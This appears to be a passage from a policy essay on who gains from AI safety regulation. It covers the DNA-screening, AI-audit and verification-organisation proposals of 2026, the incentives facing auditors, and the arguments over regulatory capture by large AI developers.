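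The rule for benchtop machines could also strengthen the screening firms. Each new machine will need a verified screener to approve its work for as long as the laboratory uses it. A manufacturer that builds a firm's screening system into its machines would also have reason to support keeping the rule, since rivals would have to match the investment.

Officials can reduce the requirements at the review every four years, but the policy does not lapse if they leave it alone. *Brucella* stayed on the select agent list through many reviews after experts had called the threat mainly historical. Reviews can also favour organised groups, because a screening firm can send a specialist to every consultation while most laboratories will be busy with research. For now, the policy is less likely to last because it covers only federal buyers, which keeps the firms' guaranteed market smaller, and because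 a future president could withdraw it without Congress. S. 3741 would remove both weaknesses.

The moral advocates may be less permanent supporters of screening than the companies that sell it. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins told *Science* that screening was necessary but only one tool among many, and wanted more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness. Monrad and colleagues write that Sentinel Bio, a philanthropic funder, would give screening a lower priority if technical change made it less useful than they had hoped. Sentinel Bio could do that by changing its grants, but a company whose only product is a verified screening tool would find it much harder to agree that the tool was no longer needed.

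## AI safety auditors and the demand for mandatory audits

The White House has asked AI developers to hire their own auditors, whereas a US government institute will test the tools that screen DNA orders. On 29 September 2026 six AI companies promised President Trump that outsiders would assess their safety controls, and in December they agreed to hire auditors by the end of the year. Illinois will require a yearly audit from 2028, and a bill in Congress would license private organisations to judge how well the largest developers manage catastrophic risks. Few firms earn much from this work yet, but several are already arguing publicly about who should be allowed to do it.

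### What an AI safety audit can cover

Suppose a developer promises in its published safety plan to test each new model for its ability to help someone make a biological weapon, and to hold back any model that helps too much. An evaluator could test the model directly by trying to get dangerous help from it. An auditor could examine the company's records to see whether staff ran the promised tests and whether the right manager approved the release. A broader review would assess whether the plan was any good and whether the people responsible for safety had the power to stop a profitable launch.

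A company can faithfully follow a weak plan, so a clean audit of its records may reveal little about its models. *Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, describes the Illinois audit as relatively modest because the auditor checks the developer against its own published framework. There is a case for starting with records, since auditors already know how to check them and testing models is harder. According to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), it remains "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to.

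No single type of firm has all the skills needed to audit AI developers. In *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, Malackowski and Malackowski (2026) point out that large accounting firms can check an organisation against a written set of controls, but would have to build knowledge of advanced AI into their methods. Specialist evaluation labs have that knowledge, but they test models and do not usually certify that a company has complied with a rule. Cybersecurity assessors are in between, because they already inspect technical systems against published standards.

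These organisations are also funded differently. METR, a non-profit that tests what advanced models can do, has relied mainly on donations. Commercial assessors charge the companies they assess, and some already sell AI assurance that no law requires. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a new service offered jointly by the American accountants' professional body and AIUC, a start-up that certifies AI agents. It combines a standard audit of a company's controls with technical tests of its AI agents, which the assessors repeat every three months.

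The British government estimated in 2024 that 524 firms in the UK supplied AI assurance, only 84 of them specialists, and that together the 524 added about £1 billion a year to the economy. AI assurance covers far more than catastrophic risk. It includes checking recruitment software for bias, for example, so the estimate is a poor guide to what safety audits of the leading developers might be worth.

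### Which audits are compulsory

Much of the American debate concerns independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that a government licenses to check whether AI developers meet safety goals. Illinois chose an ordinary audit instead, and the White House let the companies choose their auditors.

| Measure | What it involves | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | An outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether safety controls work | Voluntary |
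| Illinois law | A yearly audit of large developers from 2028 | Binding |
| Connecticut pilot | Up to five IVOs, which developers may choose to use | Enacted, with voluntary participation |
| FRONTIER Act | A yearly audit of large developers, and continuing assessment of the largest by an IVO | Proposed |
| California's SB 813 | Protection from some lawsuits for developers that met a private body's standards | Failed |
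| EU AI Act | Conformity assessment of certain high-risk AI systems | Binding |
| EU Digital Services Act | Independent audits of very large online platforms and search engines | Binding, but not specific to AI |

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's SpaceX (which now includes xAI) signed the White House accord on AI safety. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. Each company should have controls that monitor its models, an internal team that checks the controls, an external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work, and a committee of independent directors that receives the reports. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it created no new legal requirement.

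The companies later agreed to hire an auditor by 31 December "to monitor model safety", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that nobody has set a date for the auditors to finish. The companies have until 31 January 2027 to put minimum standards for their controls in place, so an auditor may arrive a month before there are standards to audit against. The companies have also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards, so the auditors' customers will help decide what the auditors check.

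Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and its audit requirement begins a year later (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audits apply to developers with annual revenues above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations (Cooley, *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation*, 2026). Each developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. California and New York also require large developers to publish safety plans, but neither requires an audit of them.

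The developer chooses and pays the auditor. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), a version of the bill from May, prohibits payment that depends on the audit's result and any financial interest of either side in the other. It would let a developer comply by following a federal law instead, but only if that law required independent audits at least roughly as strict as Illinois's. The Illinois audits would therefore continue if Congress passed a weaker law that didn't override the state's.

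Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). Industry had already objected to the audits in an earlier draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create two checks. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would need a yearly audit, much like the one in Illinois. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending would also have to hire an IVO licensed by the Commerce Department. The auditor would check whether the developer had followed its safety plan, while the IVO would assess whether the plan was good enough.

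The IVO would report at least every six months, sending its findings to the government and the developer at the same time. The developer would have 14 days to say how it would fix any problems, and the IVO would have another seven to say whether the plan was enough. If the IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend the model. A developer that broke these rules could face a penalty of $1 million a day.

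The bill treats a developer's precautions as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An IVO would therefore have to estimate both, but neither accountants nor model testers have much practice weighing a new technology's benefits against a disaster that has never happened.

Connecticut Governor Ned Lamont signed a broad AI law on 27 May, according to the National Law Review's *Senate Bill 5 and the New Compliance Frontier for AI in Connecticut* (2026). The law includes a pilot program for independent verification organizations (IVOs) that will run from July 2027 to June 2030. According to an official analysis by the Connecticut General Assembly (2026), written before the final vote, each IVO will propose its own definition of acceptable risk and a way of measuring it, subject to approval by the state's consumer protection department.

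A developer that passes can show its certificate in court if someone sues it over an injury or property damage that the IVO's checks were meant to prevent. The certificate won't help if the developer was reckless, misled the IVO or ignored its instructions, and it has no force in cases brought by the state's lawyers. *Sweeping AI, Online Safety Bill Impacts All Industries*, from CBIA, the state's main business association, still lists this limited pilot among the group's concerns.

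Two California bills would require audits of companion chatbots to protect children, and each had passed one chamber by August, according to Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* (2026). Virginia has told a state commission to study independent verification organizations (IVOs). The EU's rules also create work for assessors, but the amount is limited because providers of many high-risk AI systems can carry out their own conformity assessments.

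### What the audit firms are asking for

Three articles published between July and November by people in the auditing business called for stricter rules about who may audit. In each case, the rules could help the author's company.

| Author's company | What the author wants | Public reason | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schellman, a cybersecurity assessor | Minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts, outside review of assessors' work, and accreditation where appropriate | Two developers could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality | It already sells accredited AI assurance |
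| A-LIGN, a cybersecurity assessor | Rules for those who audit under the White House accord | A credible market protects the public | Cheaper, less careful firms would find it harder to undercut it |
| AIQA Global, an AI assurance company | A new profession with accreditation, peer review and discipline | Illinois requires an audit but licenses nobody to do it | A young company could help to shape the profession it belongs to |

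Avani Desai, Schellman's chief executive, argues that the accord has a large gap. It calls for independent assessment but doesn't define independence, specify who is qualified, or set out how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could hire the firm that designed its controls, or give an assessor a task so narrow that the report left out the main risks. Customers might then mistake a favourable report for a general endorsement.

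*I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), by Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN, is more explicit about auditors' financial interest. According to its summary, a credible market also protects auditors who do the work properly "from being undercut by those who don't."

The public and private reasons for mandatory audits are closely connected. Suppose a careful audit costs $2 million and a superficial one costs $300,000. If both produce a report with the same title and customers can't tell them apart, most developers will have good reason to buy the cheaper one. Careful auditors must then lower their standards or leave the market. A minimum standard prevents this and also raises the price that careful auditors can charge. The argument for a minimum standard is sound even though the people making it stand to gain.

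The harder question is where to set the standard. If regulators insisted on the kind of accreditation that cybersecurity assessors already hold, they could shut out evaluators who know much more about AI models, a clear case of raising rivals' costs. Desai doesn't ask for this. She accepts that technical evaluators and assurance professionals each have skills the other lacks, and that neither group is automatically qualified to judge a whole system. She also wants the process to be affordable for small developers, which is sensible policy and would give firms like Schellman many more customers.

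Malackowski and Malackowski, the founders of AIQA Global, are less careful about their rivals. They write that many evaluation labs have research relationships with the developers, and call this "the one arrangement the statute forbids". The May version of the Illinois bill is narrower. It forbids a financial interest in the other party and expressly allows payment for an audit, so an evaluator that has done research with a developer but not invested in it might still qualify. The founders' stricter reading would exclude some of the best-informed competitors of a company like AIQA Global.

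The historical argument for mandatory audits is more persuasive. In 1894 an insurance investigator opened a laboratory in Chicago to test electrical products, which were causing fires. It became Underwriters Laboratories. The securities laws of 1933 and 1934 relied on a profession of independent auditors. In both cases, people needed a trustworthy check before an established trade existed to provide it. But these examples show only how a useful profession can start, not whether it would admit that it was no longer needed.

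In the accounting press, Germer (2026) also welcomes the FRONTIER Act in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, but wants more independent verification and wants developers to keep records as events happen. Lawyers have an interest too. In its guide to the Illinois law, the law firm Cooley advises developers to start preparing well before 2028 and to consider which documents they can keep confidential, then offers its help.

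### The case for licensed verifiers

Most of these firms want better rules for auditors whom developers would hire anyway. The people who came up with the idea of IVOs had the larger aim of finding an alternative to conventional regulation. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, published by both AI Frontiers and the Institute for Law and AI, traces the idea's history.

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed "regulatory markets", in which developers would have to buy oversight from private regulators. The government would decide the outcomes, license the private regulators and hold them responsible for results. Dean Ball, a policy writer, developed a version called "private governance" and compared it to bank supervision. Fathom, a non-profit, turned Ball's version into model legislation and backed SB 813 in California.

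Supporters argue that legislators understand advanced AI less well than the companies building it, and that any detailed rule would soon become outdated. They say private verifiers could hire experts and revise their tests whenever the technology changed, and that competition would push them to find better and cheaper methods. Fathom (2026) praised the FRONTIER Act for these reasons, describing it as a way to build a competitive marketplace of verifiers.

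Competition improves a product only if the buyer wants a better one. A developer wants a cheaper and faster assessment, but may not want one that is better at finding reasons to delay its next model. SB 813 would have made this problem worse by giving certified developers legal protection, because a developer would then have gained most from choosing whichever approved body was easiest to satisfy.

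### Lenient auditors

According to the AI Frontiers essay, the key flaw in current proposals is that developers would typically choose and pay the organisations that certify them. This can affect the result even without a bribe. An IVO with two clients, each paying $3 million a year, would lose half its income if one moved to a more lenient competitor.

The FRONTIER Act contains several safeguards against this. IVOs would have to disclose their sources of funding and follow conflict-of-interest rules that Commerce would write. The bill expressly bans fees that depend on the result, but only for the yearly compliance audits. Officials would see each report at the same time as the developer, which would make it harder for the developer to negotiate the wording. Commerce could order a new assessment to check an earlier one, and could withdraw the licence of an IVO that approved a dangerous model.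 None of these measures would stop a developer from replacing a strict IVO when its contract ended.

Another part of the bill weakens an IVO's incentive to be strict. People who suffered losses in a catastrophe generally could not sue the IVO that had assessed the model unless they could prove, by "clear and convincing evidence", that wilful misconduct had caused death or serious injury. A small organisation could not pay for a disaster and might refuse the work without this protection. But the protection would also mean that an IVO risked its licence and reputation but very little of its money.

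The best evidence about such incentives comes from a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan. Industrial plants there had to pay for a yearly pollution audit and could choose the auditor. The researchers worked with the state regulator to change this system for a randomly selected group of about half of the 473 plants in the study.

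In the new system, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a common pool. Technicians then repeated some of the auditors' measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but 59% did. Many of their readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants also began to pollute less, presumably because they expected the regulator to receive accurate reports.

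The experiment is strong evidence that auditors respond to who chooses and pays them, but the researchers changed several things at once, and the repeat measurements may have mattered as much as the random assignment. AI assessments may be harder to check this way, because a technician can measure a chimney's emissions again and get a similar number, while two capable evaluators may disagree about what a model could do. The closest equivalent in the FRONTIER Act is Commerce's power to order a second assessment, which would work well only if there were agreed tests to repeat.

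Random assignment would also be harder with so few organisations. If Commerce licensed three IVOs, a developer would have a one-in-three chance of getting its favourite. Each time the IVO changed, new people would have to learn how a very complicated company worked. Regulators could make this happen less often by assigning an IVO for several years at a time, as long as the developer couldn't end the arrangement early.

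An evaluator like METR has less reason to please developers because it doesn't depend on their fees. But it still needs their cooperation, since a company that gave access voluntarily can refuse it next time. The Illinois measure and the FRONTIER Act would solve this access problem by giving auditors a legal right to the records they need.

### Insurance as an alternative

The essay published by the Institute for Law and AI proposes making developers buy liability insurance instead. The insurer would assess the developer to set the premium, and would lose its own money if it misjudged the risk.

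Suppose an insurer provides $1 billion of cover and thinks there is a 1% chance each year that it will have to pay the full amount. Its expected cost is $10 million a year, and it charges $12 million. If the true chance is 3%, its expected cost is $30 million, and it loses an average of $18 million a year. The insurer would be willing to spend $2 million on an evaluation that revealed the mistake. An auditor with the same information would earn its fee whether or not it looked hard enough to find the problem.

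This gives the checker a much better reason to be strict, but only up to the limit of the policy. An insurer that has promised $1 billion loses the same amount in a $1 billion accident and a $100 billion one, so it has no extra reason to prevent the larger disaster. Insurers also set prices from past claims, and there are hardly any for AI catastrophes. They might refuse to offer cover, or charge so much that only the richest developers could afford it. Competition could instead lead to prices that are too low, if an insurer eager for business persuaded itself that the risk was small.

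Another advantage of insurance is that compliance should become cheaper if the danger declines. If insurers come to think the risk has halved, competition should bring down premiums without any change in the law. The fee for a yearly audit isn't tied to the risk in this way. But insurers would still have a reason to defend the insurance requirement, because it would guarantee them customers, and they are larger and better at lobbying than any AI evaluator.

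### Auditors who defend needless audits

Auditors can fail by being too lenient while the danger is real, or by defending work that no longer does much good after the danger has declined. Solving the first problem can make the second one worse. An auditor paid from a common pool no longer needs to please any developer, but its whole income depends on keeping the law that funds the pool.

The FRONTIER Act would also give IVOs some control over their workload. Each IVO would decide how often to report, with a minimum of twice a year. It could lose its licence if it missed a serious problem, but could keep it if it had pointed out the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. It would face no similar penalty for recommending unnecessary precautions. A sensible IVO would therefore recommend too much rather than too little, unless it feared losing the client.

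That may be the right balance for a catastrophic risk, since a missed danger could do far more harm than an unnecessary test. But officials would depend on the same IVOs to tell them when the risk had fallen, because few other people would have seen inside the companies. The bill would require GAO to report every year on how many IVOs there were, whether they had enough capacity, and how independent they were from the AI industry, but not on whether the assessments were still needed.

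The bill does include one way to narrow the audit requirement. Commerce would have to review the size thresholds at least every two years and could raise them, but not lower them, without asking Congress. The SEC used a similar power over its filing categories to exempt small companies from the internal-control audit. Commerce could gradually exempt all but the very largest AI developers, even if the IVOs objected.

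The two failures can also occur together. An audit that never finds anything places little burden on the developer and gives it something to show customers and courts, so neither the developer nor the auditor has much reason to end it. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could "do more to protect AI companies than people". Connecticut's certificates carry some of this risk, because a developer that relies on one in court will want the scheme to continue. The state has limited the risk by keeping the certificates out of cases that its own agencies bring.

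### Applying the four tests

Few auditors depend on compulsory AI safety audits. Large accounting firms and cybersecurity assessors have plenty of other work, and donors fund METR. A specialist such as AIQA Global may have more at stake, but the Illinois audits are still a year away. Clients also buy some AI assurance voluntarily and would probably keep doing so if a law were repealed.

Even a federal mandate might not create a large industry. If ten developers each spent $5 million a year on audits, the total would be $50 million, about an eighth of the fees that accountants could lose under the SEC's 2026 proposal. That income could still matter a lot to a few small organisations. Connecticut's limit of five IVOs could also make each approval valuable, like the 50 accreditations in the invented example, but only if enough developers want certificates.

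The same figures suggest that developers would have little reason to fight over fees. The smallest company to count as "very large" under the FRONTIER Act would have revenues of about $1.7 billion a year, so $5 million in fees would be 0.3% of its revenue. Under the Pentagon's programme, by contrast, small contractors faced bills they could barely afford. Developers have more to fear from what an auditor might find. Cooley warns that a report could become a "roadmap" for regulators, or evidence in a lawsuit. Because there are so few developers, they could also organise against a rule far more easily than the 100,000 firms in the example.

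The auditors do not yet pass the advocacy test, because they have not had to defend an existing requirement against repeal. They have asked for new rules and for particular details in them, which fits Yandle's view that bootleggers care about how a rule is written. Schellman has defended an existing requirement elsewhere, by urging the Pentagon to keep its certification programme.

The alliance is only partly formed. Fathom and the audit firms both want private organisations to check AI developers, and Fathom's campaign could bring those firms a lot of business. The Center for Democracy and Technology also sees value in outside assessment, but its worries about weak assessors would make it an unreliable ally for firms that wanted to protect their fees. Researchers at NYU Stern hope the Illinois law will help an auditing field grow. They want this because they think the audits are useful,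 and might lose interest if the audits turned out not to be.

Nobody can judge the effect yet, because no frontier developer has undergone a compulsory audit under these laws. Skadden notes that Illinois passed its law despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state regulation of AI developers. The first real test could come before any compulsory audit, if Congress tried to override that law before 2028. The audit firms would then have to decide whether to defend a market from which they had not yet earned anything, as the Pentagon's assessors did when they had only a small part of the business they expected.

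Connecticut's pilot is a better test of whether such firms can make a rule last. It will end in June 2030 unless the legislature extends it, so the IVOs will need a new law to keep it going, as supporters of the chemical plant programme did. State officials must evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028 and recommend whether to continue, change or expand it. By then the approved IVOs could have been in business for 18 months, and they will hold much of the evidence about whether their work has done any good.

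## AI developers and safety advocates as allies and opponents

AI auditors have an obvious reason to want compulsory audits, but AI developers, who would have to pay for them, have no such reason. Yet on 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, asked Congress to require audits, put outside evaluators inside AI companies and limit how fast the technology improves. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, called the plan "regulatory capture". On this view, the leading AI companies are the bootleggers and safety advocates are the Baptists.

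### Why large developers might want rules

Yandle applied his theory to AI in the Reason article *AI's Cozy Crony Capitalism*. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked the Senate for an agency that would license powerful AI systems. Microsoft's president then compared such a licence to a driving licence, and Google's chief executive also called for regulation. Altman appealed to public safety, as a Baptist would, but he also stood to help write standards that later competitors would have to meet.

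Yandle thought officials and AI companies would meet continually to adjust the rules, instead of spending years writing a rule that was out of date when it appeared. The companies could also use these meetings to learn what their competitors were developing.

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, explains why competitive pressure might lead established AI companies to seek rules that slow their rivals. It reports that quality-adjusted prices for AI models have fallen by about 80% since 2023, and that the technical lead has moved among five or six companies, with about ten more close behind. R Street accepts that many safety campaigners are sincere, but argues that their warnings make it easier for politicians to give the companies the rules they want.

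Sacks also argued that Amodei's plan would impose fixed costs that big labs can absorb, especially if they sell a single family of models (quoted in VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). As with DNA screening, fixed costs would take a larger share of a small company's revenue. A company that adapts dozens of small models for business customers might also have to repeat some of the compliance work for each model.

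Rules could be even harder on companies that make open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Their developers can't watch for misuse or withdraw a model later. Anthropic keeps control of its models, so it could do both if a law required it. According to ChinaTechNews' *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026), Sacks objected in July to attempts to label Chinese open-weight models as products of intellectual property theft. He pointed out that American companies such as Cursor had built on one of them, and said Anthropic "doesn't want to have the competition". Users can also remove the safeguards from open-weight models, which gives safety campaigners their own reason to worry about them.

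Under Amodei's plan, developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one. If every developer has to wait, the leading company is likely to stay ahead. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to go public when Amodei first called for a slowdown, in September. But if the wait applied only to the most advanced models, Anthropic's competitors could use the time to catch up.

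These arguments give established companies a plausible motive, but Yandle and R Street name no competitor that an AI safety rule has shut out. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks accuses Anthropic's Dario Amodei*, replies that licensing does not always lead to capture and that many industries thrive under safety regulation. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, adds that training a frontier model already costs billions of dollars, so compliance would be a small extra obstacle. This answers the concern well for new frontier developers, but not for the small companies Sacks was most concerned about, whose costs depend on whether the law applies to them at all.

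### Who a size threshold covers

Legislators can exempt small companies by setting a minimum size. Under the Illinois law, for example, a developer needs an audit only if it both has more than $500 million in yearly revenue and uses more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model.

| Developer | Yearly revenue | Calculations used for its largest model | Must it buy an audit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established AI lab | $20 billion | 3 × 10²⁶ | Yes |
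| Well-funded newcomer | $80 million | 3 × 10²⁶ | No, because its revenue is too low |
| Bank that trains small models | $30 billion | 10²³ | No, because its models are too small |
| Start-up with a specialised model | $10 million | 10²² | No, on both counts |

If an audit costs $2 million, the established lab pays 0.01% of its revenue and the others pay nothing, which is the opposite of raising rivals' costs. If the newcomer's revenue passes $500 million, it will have to buy an audit too, but $2 million will be less than 0.4% of its revenue.

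Much of Sacks's complaint concerns the threshold. In October he wrote that Anthropic had drafted a bill covering models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the Illinois figure. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that he accepted some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but warned that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". He later said the threshold was about 100 times below the leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. That is a rough estimate, since developers rarely publish how much computation they use.

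Sacks is right that a fixed threshold covers more companies as computing gets cheaper. Suppose 10²⁵ calculations cost $16 million today and the price halves every two years. In six years they would cost $2 million, which many start-ups could afford. Adding a revenue threshold like the one in Illinois would exempt those start-ups however cheap computing became.

But high thresholds can leave dangerous models unregulated. A company may find a way to train a powerful model with less computation, or someone may strip the safeguards from a small one. Governor Gavin Newsom gave a similar reason for vetoing California's SB 1047 in 2024, arguing that smaller models might be as dangerous as the large ones it covered.

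A campaigner who sincerely worries about small open-weight models therefore has reason to want a low threshold, which would also serve a large developer's own interests. Researchers looking for bootleggers would learn more from a dispute over the threshold than from companies' general calls for regulation.

### What the companies supported and opposed

If large developers wanted regulation to keep competitors out, one would expect them to support most of it. Their record is much more mixed.

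| Measure | Outcome | Main positions |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 | The governor vetoed it in 2024 | OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it; Elon Musk supported it; Anthropic was cautiously favourable after amendments |
| California's SB 53 | Became law in 2025 | Anthropic endorsed it; OpenAI wanted other ways to comply |
| New York's RAISE Act | Became law in 2025 | OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the final version; a political network funded partly by OpenAI's president campaigned against its co-author |
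| EU AI Act | Became law in 2024 | Mistral and other companies sought exemptions or weaker rules |
| Federal law overriding state AI rules | Not enacted | OpenAI wants one; Anthropic would accept a narrow one with strict federal rules |
| Amodei's 2026 plan | A proposal | OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Musk backed the general direction in September |

SB 1047 would have required safety precautions for the most expensive AI models. Three of the companies best able to afford these precautions opposed the bill, which is hard to reconcile with Sacks's charge. Anthropic also objected to the early version. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) quotes Amodei's argument that the science of testing AI was too young for legislators to be very prescriptive. After amendments, Anthropic told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

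SB 53 required less, mainly that large developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Anthropic already published such plans, so complying took little extra work, and the law required its competitors to publish them too. That could be a small case of raising rivals' costs, but the rivals were other large companies. OpenAI asked California to accept compliance with similar European or federal commitments instead.

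Smaller companies have also lobbied to weaken rules. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues describe industry attempts to widen the EU AI Act's exemption for open-source models and to raise its computing threshold. Cédric O, a former senior French official who had co-founded the start-up Mistral, lobbied for a provision that would have exempted the company. Mistral was trying to catch up with the American leaders, so if the lobbying had succeeded, it would have been regulatory capture by a newcomer.

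Large companies disagree most clearly about pre-emption, where a federal law stops states from making their own rules. OpenAI published a proposal for federal regulation in June 2026. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that the proposal specified pre-emption far more fully than the danger thresholds, the methods of measurement or the organisations that would do the assessing. If Congress settled pre-emption first, OpenAI would be free of state laws before the federal safeguards were ready.

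Anthropic (2026) published its own framework the same month, and its *Policy on the AI Exponential* says pre-emption should be "surgical". According to The Decoder, Anthropic wants Congress to override state law only if the federal rules are at least as strict. Anthropic also proposes a system for rating evaluators and assigning them to developers, so that a developer couldn't pick the most lenient one. A company that wanted only the appearance of regulation would have little reason to give up choosing its own evaluator.

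Amodei's November plan keeps most of these positions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as saying that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas, and that complying with the law should not protect a company from lawsuits. Both would be major concessions for a bootlegger, because a large developer would benefit from a single set of rules and from legal protection.

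The other companies' support for a slowdown has been less specific. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that the four biggest labs endorsed one within nine hours in September. On the day of Amodei's second essay, OpenAI's leaders proposed shared limits on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), and the head of Google DeepMind backed a global agreement to keep humans in control. These statements don't commit the companies to a particular bill, and no new law had followed eleven weeks after the September statements.

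### Election spending on both sides

AI companies' owners and executives also spent heavily on the 2026 elections, mostly through super PACs, which are political committees that can spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

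Leading the Future, the largest network, wants light regulation and a single national rulebook. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, each gave it $25 million. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among its biggest donors. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes the network's aim as blocking state AI rules and punishing the legislators who promote them.

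The rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic gave millions more to a related non-profit on condition that none of it was spent on elections. That condition may matter less than it seems, because the gift could free other donors' money for campaigning.

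The networks' biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act, who ran in a Democratic primary for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Their combined spending made up more than a quarter of all AI super PAC spending on congressional seats. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

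Neither network did well in November. Leading the Future's largest expenditure on a competitive race was $4.8 million for a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost. Most Republicans backed by either network also lost. Sledge found that by late October only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to competitive general-election races, after public anger about data centres and jobs had made AI money unpopular. The money may not have been wasted, since the threat of an expensive campaign could still deter legislators from sponsoring a bill.

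Election records also don't fully show who paid for what. Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). A watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

The spending is strong evidence that the AI industry is not a single group of bootleggers. The bootlegger charge is particularly hard to apply to Brockman, because he signed OpenAI's November call for limits after helping to fund a network that opposed state rules. He may want strict national rules, or he may prefer national rules because he expects them to be weaker than state rules.

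### Capture can also produce weak rules

Sacks uses "capture" to mean rules so demanding that only large companies can afford to comply with them. Wei and colleagues use it for any outcome that harms the public because of industry influence, including a weak rule or no rule at all. In January and February 2024, they held 17 interviews with AI policy experts, mostly in the United States, including congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks. They contacted nobody who then worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI.

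Most of the experts worried that industry influence would make regulation too weak. Only three discussed companies using regulation to affect competition, and two of them doubted that it mattered. One said that AI developers had not yet turned their products into successful businesses, so they had little to protect. That was a reasonable point in early 2024 but is much weaker now. The other said that regulatory barriers hardly mattered when a single training run could cost $1 billion.

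In 15 of the 17 interviews, the experts also mentioned that companies gain influence through agenda-setting, which means steering officials towards some problems and solutions and away from others. Direct advocacy came up in 13 interviews, influence over academic research in 10, and campaign donations in four. Looking only at donations would therefore miss most of what worried these experts.

The study is better evidence of how capture might happen than of how often it does. The researchers found experts to interview partly through their own contacts, and they counted how many mentioned each kind of influence but did not measure how much it changed policy. Most experts did not think that companies had already captured American AI policy. But one described a motive close to the one Sacks suspects, saying that large companies may want the law to require what they already do, so that competitors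 have to match their spending.

Yew and Judge argue that companies can weaken regulation less visibly by using technologies meant to protect the public to avoid existing laws or discourage new ones. A company that encrypts messages so that it can't read them, for example, also avoids the cost of handing them to investigators. In comments on a draft of the EU AI Act, Google wanted priority for tools that protect personal data, and noted that using them would make it harder to give regulators direct access to the data.

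Yew and Judge apply the same argument to AI safety. A company that tests its own models can present itself as the expert on testing, persuade officials to rely on voluntary promises, and argue that the science is too new for binding rules. It can do this even if its tests are useful, and Yew and Judge don't claim that the technologies fail to protect people. But their argument has a problem similar to Yandle's, because almost any safety work could also help a company resist regulation. The argument also fits Anthropic's recent behaviour poorly. In 2024 Amodei argued for caution because testing was new, but by 2026 he wanted compulsory audits and government power to block dangerous models.

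### Where campaigners and companies disagree

Companies and safety campaigners disagree most about whether developers should keep building more powerful AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build more powerful AI first. OpenAI's leaders want developers to prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold, which would still let development continue.

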